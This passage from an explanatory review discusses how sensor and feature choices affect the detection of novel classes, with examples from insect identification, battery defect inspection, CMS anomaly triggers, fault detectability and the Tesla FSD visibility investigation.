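Adding X-rays helped, but the detector still rejects more than half of the good electrodes. That makes it of little use to a factory, and Sui and colleagues acknowledge that it is not ready for one. Part of the last improvement comes from their new way of choosing which flawless examples to store, rather than from the X-rays.

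Two other methods that used both sensors had AUROCs of 0.834 and 0.833, slightly below the camera alone, though the gap is smaller than the variation between test runs. These methods learn to predict one sensor's features from the other's and treat a large error as a sign of a defect. That makes sense when the sensors record the colour and shape of the same surface, but the density inside an electrode is hard to predict from its surface, so the predictions can fail on flawless patches too.

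None of these three benchmarks compares colour photographs with grey copies of them, so they leave the value of colour for stream insects open.

### Finding a new species from its DNA

For insects, DNA barcodes provide a very different second measurement. A barcode is a short, standard stretch of an animal's DNA, usually from the COI gene. Biologists compare it with a library of barcodes from identified species. They can also sequence a whole sample at once to get a list of the species in it, but they can't then match each animal to its species.

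A list of species identified from DNA can reveal a novel class without a camera. If a stream sample contains the DNA of a caddisfly that the image classifier was never trained on, someone can discover this by comparing the DNA list with the classifier's list of classes. They would still need to find that caddisfly among the photographs.

In *Improving Taxonomic Image-based Out-of-distribution Detection With DNA Barcodes*, Impiö and Raitoharju (2024) proposed using DNA barcodes to help image classifiers detect new species. They assumed that a classifier will usually mistake a new species for one of its close relatives, because close relatives tend to look alike.

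1. The classifier names every photograph, and a novelty score ranks them from most to least suspicious.
2. The program takes the most suspicious 40%.
3. It moves photographs to the front if the classifier gave them the name of a taxon whose DNA is close to that of the new one. Photographs with the same name stay in order of their novelty scores.
4. It does the same with the other 60% and puts them after the first group.

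A test of the method used 460,009 photographs of 39 groups of freshwater animals, leaving out each group in turn as the novel one. With the highest class probability as the novelty score, the DNA step raised the average AUROC from 0.804 to 0.863. The false alarm rate at 95% detection fell from 50% to 40%.

The method worked best for the caddisfly *Polycentropus irroratus*. The classifier labeled 95% of its photographs as another species in the same genus, which was also its closest relative by DNA. The method did badly for *Sphaerium*, a genus of small clams. The classifier labeled 41% of those photographs as a caddisfly whose DNA was almost the least similar of all. Across all pairs of groups, the correlation between DNA and misidentification was fairly weak, at −0.38.

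These results are probably somewhat optimistic. The 40% share was the one that worked best on the same data, and the program had been given the identity of the single new group in advance. Impiö and Raitoharju also took one DNA sequence for each group from a public database, rather than from the photographed animals.

The method also still relies on the photographs to tell a new species from its relatives. Suppose the classifier labels 100 of the 1,000 larvae in a sample as the new species' closest relative, but ten of those 100 belong to the new species and look exactly like the other 90. An expert would know from the DNA list to search those 100 first, but not which ten to pick.

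Sequencing each larva separately would solve that problem, and researchers are now assembling collections that match photographs with DNA. *A multi-modal dataset for insect biodiversity with imagery and DNA* (2025) provides both for individual insects and for whole traps, and *CLIBD* (2024) links images with DNA to monitor biodiversity on a large scale. But photographs are still needed because, as Impiö and Raitoharju note, DNA methods are still poor at counting animals.

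### Mosquitoes that look the same

In *Mosquito species identification using convolutional neural networks with a multitiered ensemble model*, Goodwin, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2021) tested how well photographs alone could reveal new species. They took 12,977 photographs of 2,696 mosquitoes from 67 species. Most of the mosquitoes came from the wild, and many had lost legs, scales or hairs in the trap.

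In each of 25 rounds, a network learned to identify 16 mosquito species. A separate detector then learned from examples of other species to reject unfamiliar mosquitoes. About 11 more species were left out of all training. The table gives the share of mosquitoes that the detector correctly accepted or rejected, averaged over images and over species.

| Mosquitoes | Correct, by image | Correct, by species |
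|---|---|---|
| The 16 species the network could name | 80.8% | 75.8% |
| Other species used to train the detector | 97.1% | 97.3% |
| Species kept out of training | 80.8% | 88.7% |

Goodwin and colleagues report that the detector rejected 92.2% of the images of unknown species, but about three-quarters of those images showed species in its training data. For novel species, the detection rate was 80.8%, with a false alarm rate of 19.2%.

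That is very close to BugID's result from 11 years earlier, although the novel animals in this test were generally closer relatives of the known ones. The detection rate varied widely between rounds, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. Naming the 16 known species was much easier, with 97% accuracy.

*Anopheles gambiae*, one of the main carriers of malaria in Africa, is a group of closely related species. Goodwin and colleagues treat the group as one class because its members are too similar to separate, and label it "s.l.", short for *sensu lato* or "in the broad sense". Their system would therefore not flag a member missing from the training data as new if it looked like the others.

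If two species look exactly the same, no rule can tell them apart in photographs from any camera, just as no rule could tell species B from species C by shape. Telling them apart requires a different kind of measurement, such as DNA sequencing.

It is hard to know which species are in this position, because a camera may record differences that experts overlook. Goodwin and colleagues describe how Couret and colleagues trained a network on 17 classes, including separate species from the *Anopheles gambiae* group, and reported an accuracy of about 97%. But many of those mosquitoes came from laboratory colonies. Inbred colonies can lose traits found in wild mosquitoes or acquire new ones, so the network may have learned to recognise the colony instead of the species. A convincing test would use wild mosquitoes from several places and identify each one by its DNA.

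DNA barcodes can also fail to distinguish species, because a barcode covers only a small part of an animal's DNA and two species may have the same sequence there. Goodwin and colleagues tested a different stretch of DNA in some of their mosquitoes.

### How common are these blind spots?

The experiments show that a sensor can miss a novel class, but not how often this happens in use, because people chose which defects and species to test.

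The mix of defects in a benchmark can differ greatly from the mix in a factory. The electrode collection has between 20 and 53 patches of each type of defect, however often each type occurs on the line. Suppose a benchmark contains 35 scratches, which a camera can show, and 35 internal cracks, which it can't, so half of the defects are invisible to the camera. If a factory produces 99 scratches for every internal crack, only 1% of its defects are invisible to the camera. In a factory where most defects are internal cracks, the benchmark's figure of 50% would be too low.

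Choosing already known defects can also hide the worst blind spots. Sui and colleagues started with patches that looked wrong or had some measurable physical fault, so a defect with neither sign had little chance of entering the collection. Li and colleagues count an object as defective only if the defect is visible to at least one of their three sensors, so their figure of 13.5% leaves out anything that all three miss. They suggest that X-rays could reveal more internal defects.

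The insect tests have a similar limit. The researchers could already identify every "new" species in them and had deliberately left those species out of training. The same is true of most of Open-Insect's moths.

Discoveries in nature are better evidence that unknown species turn up without anyone planting them. Goodwin and colleagues write that genetic tests have detected many mosquito species that have not yet been formally described. *CLIBD* cites a study in which, according to its title, barcoding helped raise the number of species by a third among "presumably well-investigated moths". But a species can go unnoticed because nobody has looked closely, so we can't tell from these discoveries how many of the new species a camera would have missed.

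Measuring what share of the objects accepted by the first sensor belong to new categories would require a random sample of those objects. If a laboratory barcoded 300 randomly chosen larvae that its image system had accepted as known and found no new species, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the accepted larvae belonged to new species. Barcoding 300 larvae chosen because they looked odd would not support that conclusion.

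## Choosing sensors and stored data for categories not yet known

A builder who wants inputs that will reveal new categories has no examples of those categories to test the inputs on, but can treat one of the known classes as if it were new.

### Hiding a known class

Researchers already hide classes to compare finished detectors, as Garrepalli did. *Open-set Recognition based on the Combination of Deep Learning and Ensemble Method* (2021) hid three of seven kinds of traffic scenario and repeated the test five times with different random choices. BugID's builders hid one stonefly taxon at a time to set their rejection threshold. A builder can adapt the test to rank features:

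1. Set a few known classes aside for a final check.
2. Hide one of the remaining classes and choose the classifier's features using only the others.
3. Build a novelty detector on those features, with a threshold that allows 5% false alarms.
4. Add one candidate feature to the detector, reset the threshold to keep 5% false alarms, and record how many more examples of the hidden class it rejects. The candidates include features that the classifier did not need.
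5. Repeat this for every candidate and every hidden class.
6. Give the detector the features that helped most, and test it on the classes set aside at the start.

Suppose a builder knows four species.

| Species | Body | Gills | Colour | Legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow | Tufted | Brown | 6 |
| 2 | Broad | Tufted | Brown | 6 |
| 3 | Narrow | Plain | Brown | 6 |
| 4 | Broad | Plain | Green | 6 |

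Body and gills together identify all four species, so ordinary feature selection drops colour. The builder then hides species 4 and uses a simple detector that flags any single value absent from the other three species. Species 4 has a broad body and plain gills, but species 2 is also broad and species 3 also has plain gills, so neither feature raises an alarm. Colour does, because only species 4 is green. Over the four rounds, colour exposes one hidden species, while body and gills expose none.

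A detector that checks combinations of features would catch species 4 without colour, because no other species is both broad and plain-gilled. This works with two clean features, but with 50 features, nearly every larva has some combination that no earlier larva had, and the detector can't flag them all.

Leg count is the same in every known species, so it scores zero whichever one the builder hides, even though it would distinguish an amphipod from all of them. Colour would score zero in the earlier example of species A, B and C for the same reason. The test can therefore justify keeping a feature that duplicates others, but not one that is the same in every known class.

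This is a serious weakness, because the same people chose all the classes for the same purpose, so the hidden ones tend to resemble the rest. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) separates classes that builders have sampled and know to be outside the task from classes they have never sampled. A hidden class can only stand in for the second kind. Builders can make the test harder by hiding larger groups, such as all the caddisflies in BugID's 54-group collection, but they would still learn little about how the classifier would handle leaves.

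The number of hidden classes also limits what the test can show, no matter how many photographs each class has. If a feature would expose one new class in ten, it has a 39% chance of exposing none of nine hidden classes. With 54 hidden classes, that chance falls to 0.3%. Both figures assume that new classes are like a random draw from the known ones.

### Faults that leave no trace

Unlike entomologists, control engineers often have equations for the machine they want to monitor, so they can work out in advance whether a fault would change any sensor's reading.

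In this example, one water tank sits above another. Ten litres of water a minute flow into the upper tank, through a pipe into the lower tank, and then to a drain. The normal outflow from each tank, in litres a minute, equals its water level in centimetres, so both levels settle at 10 cm. The table gives the levels after something has changed and the water has settled again.

| Change | Upper level | Lower level |
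|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Upper tank leaks 2 litres a minute | 8 | 8 |
| Lower tank leaks 2 litres a minute | 10 | 8 |
| 2 litres a minute seep from the upper tank into the lower | 8 | 10 |
| Inflow falls to 8 litres a minute | 8 | 8 |

If the only sensor is in the upper tank, its readings contain no information about the lower leak. A sensor in the lower tank responds to both leaks, but an engineer can't tell them apart from its readings alone. With both sensors and a known inflow, the engineer can distinguish all the faults in the table.

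The general rule uses three matrices. *A* describes how the system's variables affect one another, *E* describes where each fault acts, and *C* picks out what the sensors read. *Thermal Fault Detection and Localization Framework for Large Format Batteries* (2021) states that fault *i* is detectable if *CA*⁻¹*E*ᵢ is not zero, where *E*ᵢ is that fault's column of *E*. Apart from its sign, *A*⁻¹*E*ᵢ is the amount by which the fault shifts each variable once the system settles. For the lower leak it is (0, 1), so a sensor in the upper tank shows no change once the levels settle. The condition does not account for noise, so a fault can meet it and still be too small to notice.

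A reading is evidence of a fault only if something else predicts what it should have been. If nobody measures the inflow, an upper leak looks the same as a reduced inflow, even with both level sensors. The lower leak is still detectable, because the two levels should be equal at any steady inflow. Engineers call a signal like the difference between the levels a residual. *Structural Systems Theory* (2020) explains that they design residuals to respond to faults and ignore ordinary disturbances. *Optimal Sensor Placement in Lithium-Ion Battery Pack for Fault Detection and Isolation* (2020) likewise explains that diagnosing battery faults requires redundant information, which extra sensors provide.

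Engineers can often do this analysis before they know the exact values in the equations, using only a list of which variables appear in each one. Krysander and Frisk published an algorithm in 2008 for placing sensors this way. *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis Capabilities for Wind Turbine Hydraulic Pitch Systems* (2023) applied this kind of analysis to the hydraulics that adjust the angle of a turbine's blades. In a version of the model with fewer sensors, no fault was detectable. To tell faults apart as well as that version allowed, engineers had to measure the position of each of three cylinders and the pressure in one chamber of each.

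Most of these methods begin with a list of faults. *Sensor Placement for Online Fault Diagnosis* (2022) starts by listing every fault scenario, and *Generic Detectability and Isolability of Topology Failures in Networked Linear Systems* (2020) looks for the fewest sensors that would detect the failure of any single link in a network. Using only the sensors needed for the listed faults carries the same risk as feature selection. An engineer who lists only the two leaks, and only wants to know that something is leaking, needs one sensor in the lower tank. If water seeps from the upper tank into the lower, which isn't on the list, that sensor still reads 10 and misses the fault.

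The equations can also cover faults that nobody has named. When both levels are measured and the inflow is known, any lasting gain or loss of water in either tank changes at least one reading, whatever causes it. If there are fewer independent sensors than variables, some gains and losses cancel out in the readings. An engineer can calculate which ones and decide whether they matter.

But the guarantee covers only the quantities in the equations. If the inflow turns salty, for example, neither level changes. Insect classifiers lack even this guarantee, because nobody has equations for how an undescribed species will differ from the known ones.

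### Storing what the software ignores

Restoring a feature that software dropped requires the original recordings, which a project like BugID can keep cheaply. An uncompressed photograph from a 5-megapixel colour camera takes up about 15 megabytes, so 10,173 of them, the size of the largest BugID collection, would need about 150 gigabytes, which fits easily on one ordinary disk.

The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, produces far too much data to store in full. Bunches of protons cross inside its CMS detector up to 40 million times a second, and each crossing counts as an event (Musich, 2024, *Description and performance of the current CMS trigger*). A system called the trigger immediately selects which events to keep.

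| Stage | Events per second |
|---|---|
| Before the trigger | 40 million |
| After the hardware trigger | 110,000 |
| After the software trigger | About 7,500 |

At about 1.2 megabytes each, the surviving events fill 9 gigabytes of storage a second. Keeping everything would take about 48,000 gigabytes a second. (The 40 million is the maximum crossing rate; Trocino (2025), in *Overview of the trigger and DAQ systems in CMS*, puts the actual collision rate at about 30 million.)

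Keeping a random sample of events instead would capture too few Higgs bosons. According to Musich, the collider makes about one Higgs boson a second. If CMS kept 7,500 events a second at random, it would record a Higgs boson about once every 90 minutes.

So physicists select events by their expected signature. The hardware trigger has about 4 microseconds to compare each event with a menu of patterns, such as two energetic muons (heavier relatives of the electron). It permanently discards most events that match nothing on the menu. This limits every later analysis, as Vami (2026) points out in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*.

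The loss can be large. Some long-lived particles would travel away from the collision before decaying, leaving hundreds of hits in the outer muon detectors of CMS but no tracks nearer the collision. CMS could add triggers for this signature only after somebody had thought of it. According to CERN's *The CMS Trigger System for Run 3*, the new triggers were 3 to 20 times as efficient at selecting such events as the earlier general-purpose ones. A search for one type of long-lived particle then matched the earlier results with less than 40% as much data.

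CMS also has two ways to store more events. "Parking" postpones processing until computers are free but saves the full data, which preserves features that nobody has thought of yet. "Scouting" saves only a summary of about 7 kilobytes, compared with about 1 megabyte for the full event, and loses any feature not in the summary. In 2022 CMS recorded 30,000 scouting events a second, more than eleven times as many as it sent for prompt processing, and they took up less than a tenth of the space in total. CMS is also testing a system that records coarse summaries of all 40 million events a second.

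### Triggers that look for anything unusual

CMS now runs two novelty detectors, AXOL1TL and CICADA, in its hardware trigger. Both were trained on a random sample of events, without any example of new physics.

AXOL1TL receives up to 19 objects that the trigger has already reconstructed, such as muons and jets (sprays of particles), according to *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025). It is a variational autoencoder, in which one network (the encoder) compresses each event to a few numbers and another (the decoder) rebuilds the event from them. Training also pulls the numbers for common events towards zero, while those for unusual events tend to end up further away. In the version that ran in 2024, the trigger used only the encoder and took the sum of the squared numbers as the novelty score, which saved the time and circuitry the decoder would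 have needed.

CICADA works on an earlier stage of the data. Its input is an 18-by-14-pixel image of the energy deposited in the calorimeters, the parts of the detector that measure particle energies. The researchers trained a large autoencoder to reconstruct typical images and used its reconstruction error as the novelty score. This network was too big for the trigger, so they trained a much smaller one to predict its scores. Because CICADA receives the energy data before other software has grouped it into objects, it can pick up many faint, scattered deposits that would not form an object. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) identifies such patterns as CICADA's strength.

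In 2024 the two triggers selected more than four billion events. *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) reports that almost 740 million of these would otherwise have been lost, because no other hardware trigger selected them. Vami says this took up less than 1% of the hardware trigger's total output. As a check, the physicists looked at pairs of muons in the AXOL1TL events and found clear signs of two known particles, the J/psi and the rarer Z boson. The Z boson stood out more, as expected if the score measures rarity.

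Ordinary triggers had already caught more than four-fifths of the selected events. The CMS Collaboration acknowledges that both detectors tend to select busy, high-energy events, which the existing triggers cover well. The detectors also need regular retraining, because their scores drift when conditions in the collider change. No one yet knows whether the 740 million events contain anything new, because finding out will require a statistical analysis of the whole sample.

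The hardware trigger does not read the tracker, the innermost part of CMS, which records the paths of charged particles. AXOL1TL and CICADA therefore could not distinguish a new particle from known ones if it differed only in its tracks.

In 2025, CMS introduced a fifth version of AXOL1TL, which uses reconstruction error as its score and adds a stage that learns features without labels. Giacalone (2026) reports in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* that, for most simulated signals, this version selects a larger share of events than the fourth at the same total rate. ATLAS, the collider's other general-purpose experiment, has deployed a similar trigger, GELATO. At the hardware stage, GELATO keeps only one event a second, though the target is 500.

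Searches of stored data give a better idea of how much sensitivity a general method loses. Vami describes five anomaly detection methods that CMS applied to pairs of jets recorded from 2016 to 2018. None found a convincing excess. In tests with simulated signals, all five were more sensitive than a general search that ignored the jets' internal structure, but less sensitive than a search designed for the signal being tested. A filter designed for jets with two prongs (two separate cores of energy) improved the search for a two-prong signal but was much worse than no filter for a three-prong signal. An input chosen for one expected category can therefore make another harder to detect.

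Most classifier builders have an easier storage problem than CMS. A laboratory that can't keep every photograph can keep those its detector flags and a random sample of those it accepts. The flagged photographs are the most likely to show new classes that the current features can reveal. Only the random sample can preserve examples of classes that those features miss, provided the classes are not too rare. Suppose the laboratory processes a million larvae and one in 1,000 belongs to an undetected species. A random 1% sample would contain about ten larvae of that species, enough for the laboratory to find it later by adding a colour feature.

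### Changing the inputs after a surprise

No choice of inputs will prevent every failure, so builders also have to plan for changing the inputs. In the 2024 talk, Dietterich sorted repairs by difficulty. If a detector flags a new kind of object, engineers can collect examples of it and retrain the classifier. If something blocks the view in an unexpected way, they may have to add a sensor that the obstruction does not affect. A new kind of hazard may require both new sensors and new state variables, the quantities a system uses to describe its situation.

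It can be hard to discover that the harder repairs are needed. Dietterich cites the safety researcher David Woods's observation that surprises often don't show up in the standard sensors. Dietterich's own example is a car that must stay at least two metres from pedestrians. If a pedestrian jumps out of its way, the car can measure more than two metres and record no problem. To detect the near miss, it would have to calculate what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still.

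Dietterich recommends keeping the design process "on standby" so that engineers can reopen it. For input choice, that would mean recording each feature and sensor the builders rejected, and why. For example, if they record that they rejected colour because it did not improve the naming of nine stoneflies, engineers can reconsider that decision when mayflies turn up. A list of only the features in use would omit that reason.

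*Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) also explains why finished designs tend to be vulnerable to surprises. Engineers optimise for cost, weight and power, which leaves a system robust to the hazards they knew about and fragile to others. The single sensor in the lower water tank is an example.

### What the road-vehicle standards ask

The international standard ISO 21448 (2022) gives carmakers guidance on hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as poor camera images when facing low sun. It includes hazards that nobody has listed, and divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the carmaker knows about them.

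For known hazards, ISO 21448 calls for the maker to identify the conditions that trigger them and reduce the risk, for example by improving a sensor, adding a different type, or restricting where the system may drive. For unknown hazards, it calls for a search by analysis, simulation and road tests until there is evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also calls for makers to keep looking for new hazards once the vehicles are on the road. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a companion document on AI in road vehicles, adds guidance on the data used to train and test learned components, the errors typical of them, and monitoring them in use. Neither document prescribes a set of sensors.

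Road tests alone can't show that unknown hazards are rare enough. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) gives one death in 100 million hours as an example of an acceptable risk for a driverless truck. To be 95% confident of meeting that target from road tests, a company would need about 300 million hours of driving without a death. A thousand trucks driving day and night would take 34 years to reach that total, and any change to the software or the roads would weaken the evidence.

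### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

A well-known dispute about sensor choice concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates under a driver's supervision. Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone in mid-2021, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. Other companies, including the robotaxi operator Waymo, combine cameras with radar and lidar.

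The case for using several sensors is that they fail in different conditions. Radar works in fog and glare, and lidar measures distance directly, day or night. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued on X in August 2025 that extra sensors make a car less safe because the software has to choose between them when their readings conflict.

Disagreement between sensors has a downside. Suppose a camera and a radar make independent errors, each missing 1% of obstacles and reporting an obstacle on 0.1% of clear stretches of road. The table shows the results of two braking rules.

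| Rule | Obstacles missed | False braking |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1% | 0.1% |
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Brake only if both do | 2% | 0.0001% |

Musk's objection is strongest against a radar that often detects obstacles that aren't there, because braking for them can cause a crash. The objection applies more to combining sensors badly than to having them. A program can adjust how much it relies on each sensor to suit the conditions, giving the radar more weight in fog. In the factory tests in the previous section, extra sensors improved the average result but worsened the results for some products.

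Musk's private view may have been less firm than his public one. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on coverage by the news site Electrek, he conceded in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but held that no radar then available was good enough. The report also mentions earlier reports that he overruled engineers who had warned about rain and sunlight blinding the cameras.

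The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has been investigating Tesla's FSD in poor visibility since October 2024. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a recall, covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA (2026) suspects that FSD fails to detect when fog, glare or dust has degraded its view, and fails to warn the driver. It counts nine crashes, one fatal. Just Auto reports that in several of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, a software update might have affected three of the nine.

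These findings are preliminary. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, still describes a potential failure and asks for more information. 快科技 reports that NHTSA also requested material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that NHTSA suspects Tesla of under-reporting related crashes, so the count of nine may be too low.

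The investigation is some evidence that relying on cameras alone is risky in bad visibility, but it doesn't show whether radar would have prevented the crashes. Finding that out would require comparing similar cars with and without radar in similar weather.

It also has little bearing on new categories. Fog and low sun are known hazards, while an unfamiliar object in clear daylight is a different problem. Dietterich's 2025 talk lists novel objects, novel imaging conditions and insufficient sensors as separate causes of perception failure. A camera records a Onewheel clearly on a sunny day, so if the car fails to react, the likely causes are its learned features or its decision rule. Lidar could still help, because it can detect a solid object in the road without classifying it. But a camera system trained to estimate which parts of the road are occupied can do some of that too, so lidar's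 advantage is harder to judge here than in fog.

### When an extra input is worth having

Suppose a laboratory identifies 100,000 larvae a year and is considering a new camera that would raise its false alarm rate by one percentage point. An expert would have to check almost 1,000 more larvae each year, which would take about 33 hours at two minutes each. If 100 of the larvae belong to species that can be detected only with the new camera, and the detector catches half of them, the expert finds one for every 20 false alarms. If only two do, the expert finds about one a year, or one for every 1,000 false alarms. The laboratory could estimate which case applies by barcoding a random sample of the larvae it currently accepts, though a species as rare as two in 100,000 would require a very large sample.

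Detecting a new species once may be enough, because after an expert recognises it, the laboratory can collect examples and add it to the classifier. If 50 larvae of the species pass through and the detector has an independent 10% chance of flagging each, the chance of flagging at least one is 99.5%, so a weak input can be enough to discover species that keep turning up. The same 10% would be far too low for a car detecting obstacles, because each missed obstacle can cause a crash.

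Raw street video contains faces and number plates, so a company may have good legal and ethical reasons to delete it. Keeping only a network's features does not necessarily protect people's privacy, since the DINO features in Reiss and colleagues' tests perfectly separated unfamiliar people from a familiar one. Blurring faces before storage protects people better, but it also removes information that a later detector might need, such as where a pedestrian was looking. A compromise is to delete most recordings after a few weeks and keep a small random sample, with strict limits on who can open it.

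Sensors also need upkeep, since a dirty lens can set off false alarms just as a new lamp can. Adding a sensor late means collecting new training data for every known class. With a new insect camera, for example, somebody would have to photograph specimens of every known species again. Adding radar to a fleet of cars is a much larger job, because the hardware also has to be installed in each car.
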